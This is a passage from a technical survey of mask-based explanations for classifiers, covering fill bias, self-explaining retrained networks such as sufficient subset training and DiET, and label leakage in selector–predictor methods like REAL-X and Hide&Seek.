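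That last result is less damning than it sounds, because the test also blacks out patches. If almost any black patches change the label, the test cannot distinguish a good mask from a bad one. The deletion game is too easy on such a network for the same reason. In the preservation game, the mask has to keep extra pixels to overcome the network's bias towards "crossword puzzle", although it may need hardly any pixels if the photograph is of a crossword.

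The shape of the removed region probably matters too. Black squares scattered over a photograph resemble a crossword, and Jain and colleagues found a weaker bias with very large patches. Compact masks like those of Suhail and colleagues may therefore cause less bias than random ones, but nobody has measured this for their masks.

Blacking out patches also biases vision transformers. Jain and colleagues found that it biased ViT-S less than ResNet-50, but more than leaving the patches out did. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan in which a vision transformer correctly finds a tumour. When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan and leave the tumour visible, the model's answer changes to "healthy". This happens systematically, even when the masking avoids the central patches where tumours are most likely.

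A fill that favours "healthy" pushes the classifier towards the label that the explanation is supposed to justify, which makes small explanations of healthy scans even less informative.

### Blur, retraining and realistic infill

Blur, the mildest remedy, avoids the hard edges and black regions of a zero fill, and Jain and colleagues found less bias with it. But it also removes less information. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reports an average confidence of 0.32 in the target class when the entire image is blurred, compared with 0.001 for guessing among ImageNet's thousand classes. The blurred pixels still carry evidence, and for some photographs an empty mask, which keeps none of the original pixels, would be close to sufficient.

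Training on masked inputs works better. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches missing, most of the bias disappeared, and LIME's explanations of the network became clearly better than random ones. The transformer hardly changed, because it had little bias to remove. But the retrained network's explanations need not hold for the original, so someone auditing a classifier already in use cannot rely on retraining. Leaving out patches avoids retraining, but it works only for transformers. Jain and colleagues also could not use it to optimise their masks by gradient descent, because a patch is either present or absent.

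Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that takes less computation than retraining and leaves the classifier unchanged. It multiplies the vector of class scores by a matrix and adds a constant vector, both fitted so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the classifier's prediction on the full input. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did on medical images, text and tables, although retraining worked better on the brain scans. A matrix for ImageNet's thousand classes would have a million entries, enough to overfit.

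A flaw of both MCal and training on masked inputs is that the target stays "tumour" even when the random mask covers the tumour, so the model also learns to guess from what remains. With MCal, the explanation also describes the classifier and its correction together, so a set of input features can be sufficient for that combination but not enough to keep the label in the original classifier.

The remaining approach makes the fill realistic. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) use a generative model to fill the gaps with plausible content, given the rest of the image. They object that blur and noise differ greatly from real images and ignore how parts of an image relate. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) makes the same case for wildlife pictures. Averaging over such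 fills is the probabilistic definition with $\mathcal D$ set to the distribution of real images. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, this requires a model of the missing features given the others.

A generative model that fills in the removed part also adds information it learned from the data. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, and the classifier uses only the first: $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. If we remove feature 1 and a perfect generative model fills it in, the model restores $x_1$ from $x_2$ and the output stays the same. {2} then counts as sufficient, even though the classifier ignores feature 2. Filling in zeros would have given the right answer, {1}. Similarly, a patch of tennis court in a photograph could be enough to keep the label "tennis racket", because a generator trained on many images of courts fills in a player with a racket.

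This is the most serious objection, and it gets worse as explanations get smaller. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to replace the highlighted regions with content from the classifier's second-choice class. The method replaces at most 50% of the image because beyond that the generator often just adds another object, but a minimal explanation can require the generator to fill in 95%.

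In two other results, a realistic fill affected the answer. Hase and colleagues included one among their five replacements, averaging the classifier's predictions over words that were likely under a language model. With this replacement, accuracy often fell by over 10 points more than with the best method. They read a fall in accuracy as a sign of unfamiliar inputs, but here a plausible new word may have changed the meaning of the sentence. *Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification* (2026) identifies the style of broken frescoes with several models, one of which receives fragments with a painted-in surround. That model was the most accurate single model, but it drew roughly three times as much of its attribution from the invented surround as the others did.

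Bhalla and colleagues reject generative fills because the generator may be biased and is hard to interpret. They instead retrain the classifier so that erasing unimportant regions barely changes its output. For a frozen classifier, the best available check is to test the explanation with a fill that was not used to produce it. Fong and Vedaldi did something similar when they applied their masks with three different fills.

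*When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) trains a medical model that answers questions about images to depend on the relevant region, which it removes during training by replacing it with zeros. It then tests the model by inpainting the region instead, a method not used in training. Inpainting the region lowered the model's margin for the correct answer by 0.42 more than it did for a comparison model without this training. As a control, the same inpainting was applied to a random area of equal size and shape, and it had almost no effect (−0.03). This makes it unlikely that the inpainting itself caused the drop, although the test covered only 381 questions about 23 groups of images.

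## Retraining the classifier to explain itself

Hase and colleagues and Jain and colleagues found that training on random masks makes masked inputs familiar to a classifier, but a random mask often covers the feature that determines the label. Bassan and colleagues instead train the network on masks it generates itself. Their method, *sufficient subset training*, adds a second output that marks part of the input as the explanation, and trains the whole network to make that part small and sufficient. After training, a single pass returns both the label and the explanation, without a search for a sufficient subset.

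### Two outputs and a second pass

The network's hidden layers feed both outputs. The first, $h_1(x)$, holds the class probabilities. The second, $h_2(x)$, holds one value between 0 and 1 for each feature. A training step goes as follows:

1. Run the full input through the network to get both outputs.
2. Keep every feature whose value in $h_2(x)$ is at least $\tau$, normally 0.5. These features form the set $S$.
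3. Replace the other features by the fill $z$ and run $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ through the same network.
4. Add up three losses and update all the weights.

The total loss is

$$L = -\log h_1(x)_t \;-\; \lambda \log h_1(x_S; z_{\bar S})_y \;+\; \xi\, \|h_2(x)\|_1 ,$$

where $t$ is the correct label and $y$ is the label that the network itself gives the full input. The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. The second, the faithfulness loss, asks the masked input to receive the label $y$. Because this term uses $y$ and not $t$, the explanation of a wrong answer has to preserve the wrong answer. (Stalder and colleagues' Explainer trained on the correct labels instead.) The third term, the cardinality loss, is the familiar area penalty. Bassan and colleagues fix $\lambda$ at 1 and search only over $\xi$ and the learning rate.

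In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025) apply the same threshold and losses to a recurrent network that predicts the next step in a business process, such as a bank's handling of a loan application. They report that the second output did not hurt the predictions and sometimes improved them.

### Gradients at the threshold

A hard threshold like the one in step 2 blocks the gradient unless training uses a workaround such as the straight-through estimator. Bassan and colleagues describe none in either paper. Without one, the faithfulness loss would still train the network to recognise its own masked inputs, but it would not train the explanation output to select useful features. Only the cardinality loss would act directly on that output, and it pushes every value down, whether or not the feature is useful.

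Some of Bassan and colleagues' results suggest that the gradient of the faithfulness loss does not reach the explanation output. On MNIST with a zero fill, the explanations settle at 50% of the pixels as $\xi$ approaches zero. The researchers believe the output stays close to its random start because an arbitrary half of the pixels is already sufficient and leaves little to correct, but a missing gradient would have the same effect. The size penalty is also so small that keeping almost any pixel that lowered the faithfulness loss would lower the total loss. At $\xi = 10^{-7}$, their value for MNIST, keeping all 784 pixels adds at most 0.00008 to the loss compared with keeping none. Yet some masks shrink to about 1% of the image. Adam, the optimiser they use, rescales each gradient by its recent size, so even a tiny penalty can shrink a mask if no other gradient opposes it.

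However, when the threshold was raised to 0.9 on CIFAR-10, the explanations still contained 6.65% of the pixels on average. If the values start near 0.5, as the 50% masks suggest, a threshold of 0.9 removes nearly every pixel at first, and a loss that only pushes values down would leave the explanations empty. Something raised some of the values above 0.9, possibly a gradient through the threshold or a side effect of changes in the hidden layers that both outputs share.

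How we should read the explanations depends on whether the gradient crosses. If it does, the network learns to select the features it uses; otherwise, it mostly learns to use whatever features the second output selects.

### Small masks on images

The main image experiments use worst-case fills within 0.12 of the original pixel values. Bassan and colleagues compare their explanations with those of three post-hoc methods. Anchors searches for features that keep the label the same under most random changes to the other features. SIS is the search that Carter and colleagues used to find the scattered pixels, and "gradient search" is Fong and Vedaldi's optimised mask. In the table, "survives" is the share of test images whose label stayed the same when an attack changed the removed pixels.

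| | CIFAR-10: kept | Survives | ImageNet: kept | Survives | Time per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 20.88% | 86.47% | 20.29% | 88.94% | 119 s |
| SIS | 0.87% | 84.64% | 0.15% | 77.32% | 262 s |
| Gradient search | 60.7% | 92.41% | 78.97% | 90.92% | 267 s |
| Sufficient subset training | 12.99% | 90.43% | 0.46% | 80.88% | about 0.0001 s |

On ImageNet, the new method keeps 0.46% of the input, or about 230 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph. Anchors and gradient search keep the label more often but use 44 and 172 times as many pixels, while SIS uses fewer pixels but fails more often. In the sample pictures, Bassan and colleagues draw each kept pixel as a 5 × 5 block to make it visible, so the explanations look up to 25 times larger than they are.

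Retrained classifiers are 4.7 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones on ImageNet and 1.96 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, but 0.15 points more accurate on MNIST. Smaller weights on the two extra losses would protect accuracy, but Bassan and colleagues expect them to make the explanations worse.

A more basic problem with the table is that the three post-hoc methods explained ordinary classifiers, while the new method explained a classifier trained against the attack. When a mask keeps 0.46% of the pixels, the attack in each training step can change the other 99.54%, so the classifier learns to resist the attack almost everywhere. The 80.88% therefore reflects both the quality of the explanations and that resistance. Running SIS and Anchors on the retrained classifier would separate the two, but Bassan and colleagues don't report this experiment. If SIS found equally small and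 reliable sets there, the second output's only advantage would be speed.

The percentages also don't prove that the label survives. Bassan and colleagues varied the attack's step size on CIFAR-10 from 1/255 to 10/255 and got between 89% and 91% every time, but they tested each network with the same attack used to train it. Ten steps of 1/255 move a pixel by at most 0.04, a third of the permitted distance. Their formula for the attack also lowers the probability of the correct label rather than the predicted one. If the test uses the same formula, a wrong prediction may survive because the attack doesn't target it.

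Training on ImageNet took about 80 hours, compared with 21 for the ordinary classifier, because each step includes a second pass and an attack. SIS takes 262 seconds to explain each image, so the extra 59 hours of training save time overall after roughly 800 explanations.

On MNIST, the fill affects both accuracy and explanation size. Training with random fills raised accuracy by 0.36 points, while training with zeros lowered it by 1.26 and produced much larger explanations. These keep the classifier's label when the other pixels are black in 96.52% of cases, against 46.1% for SIS and about 16% for Anchors and gradient search. But the post-hoc explanations have the same average sizes in all three tests, so Bassan and colleagues apparently reused one set for every fill, while they retrained their own network each time. SIS is designed to return only pixels that keep the classifier confident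 under the fill used in the search, so its 46.1% score suggests that the search and the test used different fills.

### Film reviews and sentence pairs

For text, Bassan and colleagues retrain BERT on SNLI and on IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Here "survives" means the predicted label stays the same when BERT's mask token replaces every word outside the explanation.

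| | IMDB: words kept | Survives | SNLI: words kept | Survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.12% | 39.6% | 10% | 40.24% |
| SIS | 22.57% | 97.89% | 12.74% | 49.29% |
| Sufficient subset training | 28.96% | 98.05% | 39% | 95.88% |

On IMDB, SIS does as well as the new method while using fewer words and an ordinary classifier. Bassan and colleagues instead compare their 98.05% with the 23% of a variant of Anchors that substitutes similar words. The advantage of retraining on IMDB is speed, at about a millisecond per review instead of 15 seconds, but accuracy falls by 0.89 points. On SNLI, reliability improves greatly and accuracy falls by only 0.32 points, but the explanations are three times as long as those of SIS.

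Explanations that have to withstand random words are even longer, at 49.7% of the words on IMDB and 53.69% on SNLI. They keep the label in more than 95% of cases, but at about half the text, they don't save the reader much work.

Bassan and colleagues show a negative review for which the mask-token explanation keeps "found this", "off" and "Don't", and drops "really hard". They find the selection intuitive, but a person might struggle to recognise a bad review from those four words. The network has an advantage because it trained together with the output that selects the words, so the choice of words can itself become a signal. *Hide&Seek* (2026) proves that a natural-looking loss from earlier work on explanations permits this label leakage.

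### Distractor erasure tuning

Bhalla and colleagues start from an existing classifier and want to change it only as far as its explanations require. Their explanation is the smallest mask that limits the average change in the class probabilities under a given fill. A poorly chosen fill makes these masks larger, but finding the best fill would mean searching every possible distribution of images, and for some classifiers no fill may give small masks. They therefore choose the fill first, then look for a classifier for which no other fill would give smaller masks on average.

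What should such a mask contain? Bhalla and colleagues divide each input into a *signal* and a *distractor*. With $t$ as the correct label, the signal is the part kept by the smallest mask $m$ for which

$$p(t \mid m \odot x) = p(t \mid x) \quad\text{and}\quad p\big(t \mid (1-m)\odot x\big) = p(t) .$$

The signal carries as much information about the label as the whole input, and the distractor carries none. In photographs of cows and camels, the sky is a distractor. Sand is part of the signal if camels stand on it more often than cows do.

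They prove that the smallest masks recover the signal if three conditions hold:

- the classifier suits the fill in the sense above;
- the classifier is Bayes-optimal, so it outputs the true probability of each label given the input;
- the signal is not redundant, so no smaller part of the input satisfies the first equation.

The proof begins with an ideal fill, made of distractors from the data. Masked inputs then look like ordinary data, so a Bayes-optimal classifier outputs the true probabilities for them, and the smallest mask that preserves its output is the signal. If the classifier is suited to a different fill, the masks under that fill must be no larger. Since the smallest mask is unique, they must be the same.

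Photographs can easily violate the condition on redundancy. Suppose either of two racket patches reveals the label. A mask that keeps one patch leaves the other in the distractor, which still carries information about the label. The second equation therefore places both patches in the signal, although the smallest sufficient mask would keep only one. Trained networks are also never exactly Bayes-optimal. If a network ignores part of the signal, a faithful explanation should leave that part out. The proof also assumes that the distractor of one image fits into another. When the signal's position varies, a background taken from another image has a hole where that image's signal was.

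In practice, *distractor erasure tuning*, or DiET, begins with a copy $f'$ of the original classifier $f$ and a mask of ones for every training image. Write $\tilde x = m\odot x + (1-m)\odot q$ for the masked image with a random fill $q$. The method then repeats three steps:

1. Hold $f'$ fixed and adjust the masks to lower $\|m\|_1 + \lambda_1 \|f'(x) - f'(\tilde x)\|_1$.
2. Round every mask to zeros and ones, keeping fewer pixels in each round.
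3. Hold the masks fixed and adjust $f'$ to lower $\|f'(x) - f'(\tilde x)\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|f(x) - f'(x)\|_1$.

The last term is a form of *distillation*, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. It keeps the copy's outputs close to the original's on full images, and it needs no labels. The rounding happens between rounds of optimisation, so no gradient has to pass through a threshold. The fill is a single colour drawn at random from near the data's average colour. Unlike sufficient subset training, DiET optimises a separate mask for each image.

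Bhalla and colleagues tested it on ResNet-18 classifiers for which they knew roughly what the explanation should contain. In a harder version of MNIST, a digit appears somewhere on a coloured background among smaller digits and patches of noise. In a set of chest X-rays, they added a barely visible noise patch to every picture labelled "normal". When they moved the patches to the "pneumonia" pictures, accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, which showed that the classifier relied on the patch completely.

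Bhalla and colleagues scored each explanation by taking as many top-ranked pixels as the known signal contains, then dividing the overlap of the two sets by their union. DiET scored 0.461 on the digits and 0.821 on the X-rays, so about 63% and 90% of the selected pixels were in the right place. The best gradient method, FullGrad, scored 0.389 and 0.528. Grad-CAM scored 0.295 on the digits and zero on the X-rays, where its coarse map could not mark a patch near the edge. A B-cos network, which is designed to be interpretable, matched DiET on the digits with 0.465, but they could not get it to train properly on the X-rays.

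The X-ray result is more convincing because flipping the patches independently confirmed what the original classifier used. The result also held when the original classifier was trained to produce misleading gradients that point to the top left corner of every image. FullGrad's score on the X-rays fell from 0.528 to 0.004, while DiET's fell only to 0.631.

They also checked whether tuning made the classifier less sensitive to the fill. When they erased the known distractor from the digit pictures, the tuned classifier's probabilities changed by 0.027 in total, compared with 0.107 for the original. After training with random masks, the change was 0.167, worse than with no extra training. But Jain and colleagues found that random masks removed most of the bias in their network, so the benefit of training with them seems to depend on the task.

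The true signal was unknown for a collection of celebrity portraits, on which the tuned classifier predicts hair colour. The classifier kept an accuracy of 96.0% when the least important 80% of the pixels were erased, and fell to 33.9%, about chance for three classes, when the most important 80% were erased. A classifier that had learned to ignore the pixels outside the mask would give the same result even if they were informative. The result therefore doesn't establish Bhalla and colleagues' conclusion that, for their tuned classifiers, those pixels hold no information about the label.

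### Classifying through a noise mask

In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking*, Formby and colleagues use a U-Net to produce a mask $m$. The classifier, a ResNet-18, receives the masked image, filled with Gaussian noise that has the same mean and standard deviation as the image. It also processes the full image separately. Both networks train together on five equally weighted losses: a classification loss for each of the two passes, a penalty on differences between the embeddings from the two passes, a smoothness penalty, and a penalty on the distribution of mask values.

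This last penalty replaces the usual area term, $\|m\|_1$. Formby and colleagues object that a network can lower that term by dimming the whole image without selecting anything. They fit a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, to the values of each mask, and penalise its KL divergence from a target with most of its weight near 0 and 1. Without this penalty, the masks on CIFAR-100 turn almost uniformly white.

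The table gives the classifier's accuracy, with an ordinary ResNet-18 for comparison.

| | Ordinary classifier | Full image | Masked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 75.47% | 73.81% | 67.04% |
| ImageNet | 70.22% | 69.76% | 68.02% |
| Lung CT | 71.95% | 71.20% | 71.22% |
| Brain MRI | 88.16% | 87.07% | 86.02% |
| Abdominal ultrasound | 95.80% | 95.80% | 95.24% |

On ImageNet, predicting from the masked image lowers accuracy by 2.2 points, but the masks are far from minimal. Their average value is about 0.5, while the target distribution has a mean of 0.29. Carter and colleagues' network reached 64.5% accuracy on a random tenth of the pixels, so good accuracy with half the image visible is weak evidence that the mask selected the right half. Fractional mask values also leave some of the other half partly visible. In the ultrasound scans, the black background satisfied most of the penalty,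 and the masks often kept the central part of the scan.

Formby and colleagues tested the masks as explanations of the full-image prediction. Unlike Bassan and colleagues, they ran their method and its competitor, Occlusion, on the same classifier. Occlusion slides a patch over the image and records how far the class probability falls. On 500 ImageNet photographs, the insertion scores were almost equal, at 57.46 for the masks and 57.20 for Occlusion. The masks had a clearer lead on the deletion test, where lower is better, scoring 16.01 to Occlusion's 18.66.

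The masks helped with unfamiliar backgrounds. When Formby and colleagues pasted ImageNet objects onto scenes such as a beach or a desert, the retrained classifier's accuracy was 59.97% on masked images and 57.31% on full ones. The ordinary classifier's accuracy was 57.23%, and in one case it mistook a jay on a beach for a sea lion.

They do not claim that a mask fully explains the full-image prediction. If the full-image and masked predictions differ, something outside the mask affected the full-image prediction, and a person can look into it. They make a stronger claim about the masked prediction, that the classifier had only the masked image to work from. This holds for the classifier but not for the whole system, since the U-Net saw the entire image before it drew the mask.

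### The changed-model objection

All three methods explain a network that differs from the one ordinary training would have produced. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) calls this "Theseus's Paradox", because after full fine-tuning nobody can be sure that the explanation concerns the same model. Retraining is therefore unsuitable when the aim is to interpret the pre-trained model.

Self-explanation is appealing because the same weights produce the prediction and the explanation, so the explanation can in principle draw on all the information behind the prediction. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) accepts this but argues that the approach is dangerous, because a black box also produces the explanation and there is no known way to make such explanations faithful. Its main concern is language models that explain themselves in convincing prose. A mask is easier to check, since anyone can fill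 in the removed features and run the classifier again.

The objection matters less if people will use the retrained network itself. A hospital that has not yet chosen a classifier could adopt the retrained network, and the explanations would then describe the network that makes the decisions. The hospital would have to accept the loss of accuracy, which is 4.7 percentage points on ImageNet. An auditor of a system already in use can't switch to the retrained network, so the objection still applies.

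Bhalla and colleagues intend their tuned classifier as a stand-in for the original, and the two give the same label on at least 99.5% of the full test images in all three collections. But classifiers with equal outputs can have different explanations. The earlier three-feature classifier has $z = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 - 2$ and gives a positive label when $z$ is above zero. If the three features are always equal in the data, either all 1 or all 0, a retrained classifier with $z' = 6x_3 - 2$ gives the same output on every such input: 4 when the features are 1, and −2 when they are 0. For the retrained classifier, {3} is a sufficient explanation of the positive label whatever values fill the other features. For the original, feature 3 alone with zeros elsewhere gives $z = -1$, so the positive label is lost. Distillation on ordinary data cannot reveal this difference, because the two classifiers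 disagree only on inputs that never occur in that data.

A direct check is to run the original classifier on the retrained classifier's explanations. Bhalla and colleagues did this for DiET by replacing the lowest-ranked pixels with the dataset's average colour. DiET's rankings generally preserved the original classifier's accuracy better than gradient maps did. Bassan and colleagues report no such test for sufficient subset training, whose ImageNet classifier differs more from the original.

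## When the mask itself gives away the answer

A classifier that trains on masked inputs can learn from the position of the kept pixels as well as from their content. This is *label leakage*, and the risk is greatest when the network that draws the masks trains together with the network that reads them. In *selector–predictor* training, a selector $s$ sees the whole input and outputs a mask, and a separate predictor $g$ has to name the class from what the mask keeps. Both networks lower the same loss:

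$$L = -\log g\big(m \odot x + (1-m)\odot z\big)_t + \lambda \|m\|_1, \qquad m = s(x).$$

The label $t$ can come from the data or from an existing classifier that we want to explain, but the predictor is a new network either way.

L2X and INVASE, both from 2018, set the pattern for later methods. L2X keeps at most $k$ features of every input, with $k$ fixed in advance. INVASE learns a probability of keeping each feature and penalizes each one it keeps, so the size of the explanation can vary. After training, both methods produce an explanation in a single pass. Their predictors train only on masked inputs, so these inputs are in-distribution.

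### Two corner pixels

Suppose a collection of photographs has two equally common classes, A and B, and every photograph has the same grey frame. The selector identifies the class from the whole photograph, then keeps only the top left pixel for class A and only the top right pixel for class B. The other pixels are set to zero, so the predictor receives a black picture with one grey dot, and it learns to predict A when the dot is on the left and B when it is on the right. Its accuracy is perfect, although both pixels have the same value in every photograph and carry no information about the class.

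This arrangement has a lower loss than a faithful explanation. If a faithful explanation needs 200 pixels, it has the same cross-entropy but 200 times the penalty for pixels kept. Keeping no pixels for class A would lower the penalty further, since the mask would then keep only half a pixel per photograph on average.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that this is the general case. If the input determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the loss is lowest when the selector keeps at most one feature of each input. The position of that feature can also encode the selector's confidence. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, enough to encode ten classes with 78 levels of confidence each.

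When L2X was trained to keep a single pixel of each digit, its predictor reached 96.0% accuracy, against 97.8% for a network that saw the full image. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) reports a similar case with VIBI, whose predictor reached 72% accuracy from one pixel in an irrelevant area.

### Switch features

Leakage can also hide an important feature in an otherwise sensible explanation. In an example from *Hide&Seek*, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20 °C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer, so the temperature matters every day. But if zeros replace removed features, the selector can remove the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor learns to treat a temperature of exactly 0 as "warm". The predictions are just as good and the masks are smaller, but no explanation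 of a warm day includes the temperature.

Temperature is a *switch feature* here, because all that matters is whether it is above or below 20 degrees. *Hide&Seek* proves that dropping a switch in this way always gives a lower loss than keeping it, and that the switch can be missing for at least as many inputs as fall on its most common side. For a switch with two equally common sides, that is at least half of all inputs.

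Jethani and colleagues give the example of a patient with chest pain. If the patient's level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explanation that shows one of the two images but omits the troponin level hides why that image was relevant.

For some years researchers described such cases one by one. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers them all. Let $E_S$ be 1 when the method keeps exactly the set $S$, and 0 otherwise. The explanation *encodes* if, for sets and values that occur with positive probability,

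$$P(y \mid x_S,\, E_S = 1) \;\ne\; P(y \mid x_S).$$

The right side is what we can infer about the label from the kept values alone. The left side also uses the fact that the method kept these features and no others. For the corner pixels, the left side is 1 for the correct class and the right side is 0.5.

Puli and colleagues use a less extreme example throughout, with three coin flips. If $c = 1$, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c = 0$, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. An explanation that keeps $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$ always shows the relevant coin, but a reader can also infer $c$, which the explanation leaves out, from which coin was kept. Someone who knows only that $a = 1$ should give the label 1 a probability of 0.7, because $a$ is irrelevant half of the time. Someone who also knows that the method chose $a$ can infer that $c = 1$ and raise this to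 0.9.

### Training the predictor on random masks

Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random masks instead of the selector's. These masks keep each feature with probability one half, whatever the input. The shape of such a mask carries no information about the label, so the predictor has to learn $P(y \mid x_S)$ from the kept values. The selector minimizes the usual loss against this predictor, which can finish training first or train alongside the selector, with similar results. In the corner example, the code no longer helps because the predictor gives each class a probability of 0.5 whichever corner it sees.

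EVAL-X uses the same idea as a test. It trains a separate network on randomly masked inputs, then runs it on the explanations from any method. If a method's own predictor is accurate on its explanations but the EVAL-X network is not, the masks may encode the answer. The results below are for MNIST, with each method set to keep as few pixels as possible while losing at most five points of accuracy.

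| | Accuracy of own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Answering "1", the most common digit, every time would score about the same as L2X's 11.4%. BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimiser and penalty as REAL-X but trains both networks together, so the gap between the last two rows comes from training the predictor separately. BASE-X signalled some 1s and 7s by keeping only a few pixels or none.

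The pattern was the same on chest X-rays. The three jointly trained methods detected enlarged hearts with at least 73% accuracy, but under EVAL-X they scored between 51.7% and 54.0%, close to chance. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the next-best method had 2.29.

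REAL-X assumes that its predictor gives good probabilities for any subset of features, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features. This assumption is doubtful for small masks. A random mask keeps 392 of MNIST's 784 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so training practically never includes a mask that keeps only ten, and the predictor's outputs on minimal explanations are extrapolations. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained for each subset and found similar results, but that comparison is feasible only when there are few subsets.

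The selector may also exploit errors in its own predictor. This could be why REAL-X loses seven points under EVAL-X, even though both networks train on random masks. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that such errors are easy to find deliberately. Someone with access to the EVAL-X network can pick a single word from a text that makes the network output the intended label, and the test then fails to detect the code.

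The coin example shows a third weakness, which remains even with a perfect predictor. EVAL-X scores an explanation by the average log probability it gives the label.

| Explanation | EVAL-X score | Encodes? |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the coin that matters | −0.33 | no |
| Only the coin that matters | −0.44 | yes |
| Always $a$ | −0.61 | no |

Puli and colleagues prove that when explanations can be any size, the best score always goes to one that doesn't encode. But if only one feature is allowed, the leaky explanation scores best. A penalty $\lambda$ per feature has the same effect. Adding $c$ improves the score by 0.12, so REAL-X does better by leaving it out at any $\lambda$ above that. Jethani and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.05 or 0.1 in their tests with a switch, and REAL-X kept the switch for every input.

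Puli and colleagues confirmed the failure on pictures of cats and dogs cut into four patches, where the colour of one patch determines which animal picture sets the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X selected the relevant animal and omitted the colour on every image. Their own score, STRIPE-X, is the EVAL-X score minus a weight times the mutual information between $E_S$ and the label given the kept values. For the leaky coin explanation, this information is 0.10 nats. With their weight of 20, its score falls to −2.48, below the −0.61 for always keeping $a$. But the penalty is computed using additional learned models, and with a weight that large, a small error in them can give a low score to an explanation that doesn't leak the label.

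### Random draws as the fill

*Hide&Seek* (ICML 2026) keeps joint training but changes how removed features are filled in. Each one takes a value drawn at random from that feature's values in the data. If the temperature is removed on a warm day, the predictor might receive 8 °C or 24 °C, and neither value looks like a signal. The corner code fails too, because a value drawn at random for a corner pixel is the same grey as the pixel itself.

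The loss in training epoch $r$ of $R$ (an epoch is one pass through the data) is

$$L_r = -\log g\big(m \odot x + (1-m)\odot z\big)_t + \frac{\lambda_r}{n}\|m\|_1, \qquad \lambda_r = \Big(\frac{r}{R}\Big)^2 \lambda_{\max},$$

with $n$ features and a fresh random fill $z$ each time. The mask values are fractions, so a value of 0.3 mixes 30% of the real feature with 70% of the random one, and the gradient reaches the selector without a threshold. After training, a feature counts as selected if its value exceeds 0.5. The price of a feature starts near zero and grows quadratically, because a high price early on can trap training in a poor solution before the predictor has learned anything.

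The main test uses eleven independent random features. The eleventh is positive or negative equally often, and its sign decides which group of the other features determines the label. The table gives results over three such datasets.

| | Inputs where the method finds the switch (median) | Important features found | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 100% | 97–99% | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 100% | 88–98% | 76 seconds |
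| INVASE | about 51% | 83–90% | 79 minutes |
| L2X | about 58% | 44–53% | 3 seconds |

INVASE misses the switch almost exactly as often as the theory allows. If we correct only that error by hand, INVASE finds at least 99.8% of the important features, so leakage accounts for nearly all of its shortfall.

Drawing each feature separately ignores how features depend on one another. A predictor that models the data well could use an impossible combination, such as 30 °C with record sales of hot chocolate, to detect that the temperature is a replacement. This did not happen in the tests with correlated features, where Hide&Seek still found the switch more than 99.4% of the time at correlations up to 0.9. On real credit card records with artificial labels, it did better overall than INVASE and REAL-X on the three switch tasks, but between 28% and 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant.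 On a simpler task without a switch, it found 67% of the important features, while INVASE found all of them.

The mask is harder to hide in photographs than in eleven numbers. Neighbouring pixels are so similar that a kept patch stands out among independently drawn ones, so the predictor can again detect the mask's shape. *Hide&Seek* doesn't test this in its MNIST experiment, where it uses only 3s and 8s and judges the highlighted patches by eye.

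A selector that chooses based on the input can leak the label through the mask, even if the mask is strictly on/off and the fill comes from the exact distribution of the removed features given the kept ones. *Hide&Seek* argues that leakage is impossible under these conditions because the predictor cannot distinguish real values from replacements. But suppose the input is two independent fair coins and the label is the second coin. The selector keeps the first coin when it matches the second, and otherwise keeps nothing. Fresh flips replace whatever it removes. The predictor still receives two independent fair coins, exactly as in the data, but the first coin now matches the label 75% of the time, because it always matches when the selector kept it and matches half the time when it didn't.

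With nine irrelevant coins treated this way, a majority vote gives the right label 95% of the time, and the mask keeps 4.5 coins on average. If the label depends on whether ten other coins show an odd number of heads, a faithful mask has to keep all ten. At a penalty between 0.03 and 0.12 per coin kept, the leaky mask has a lower loss than keeping all ten or keeping none. Gradient descent may never find such a mask, but the fill does not rule it out.

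### An adversary

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) adds a second selector that works against the predictor. The predictor is called Arthur, the selector that helps him is Merlin, and the adversary is Morgana, after a kind of interactive proof in computer science. Arthur receives a set of features without knowing which selector chose them, and he may answer "don't know".

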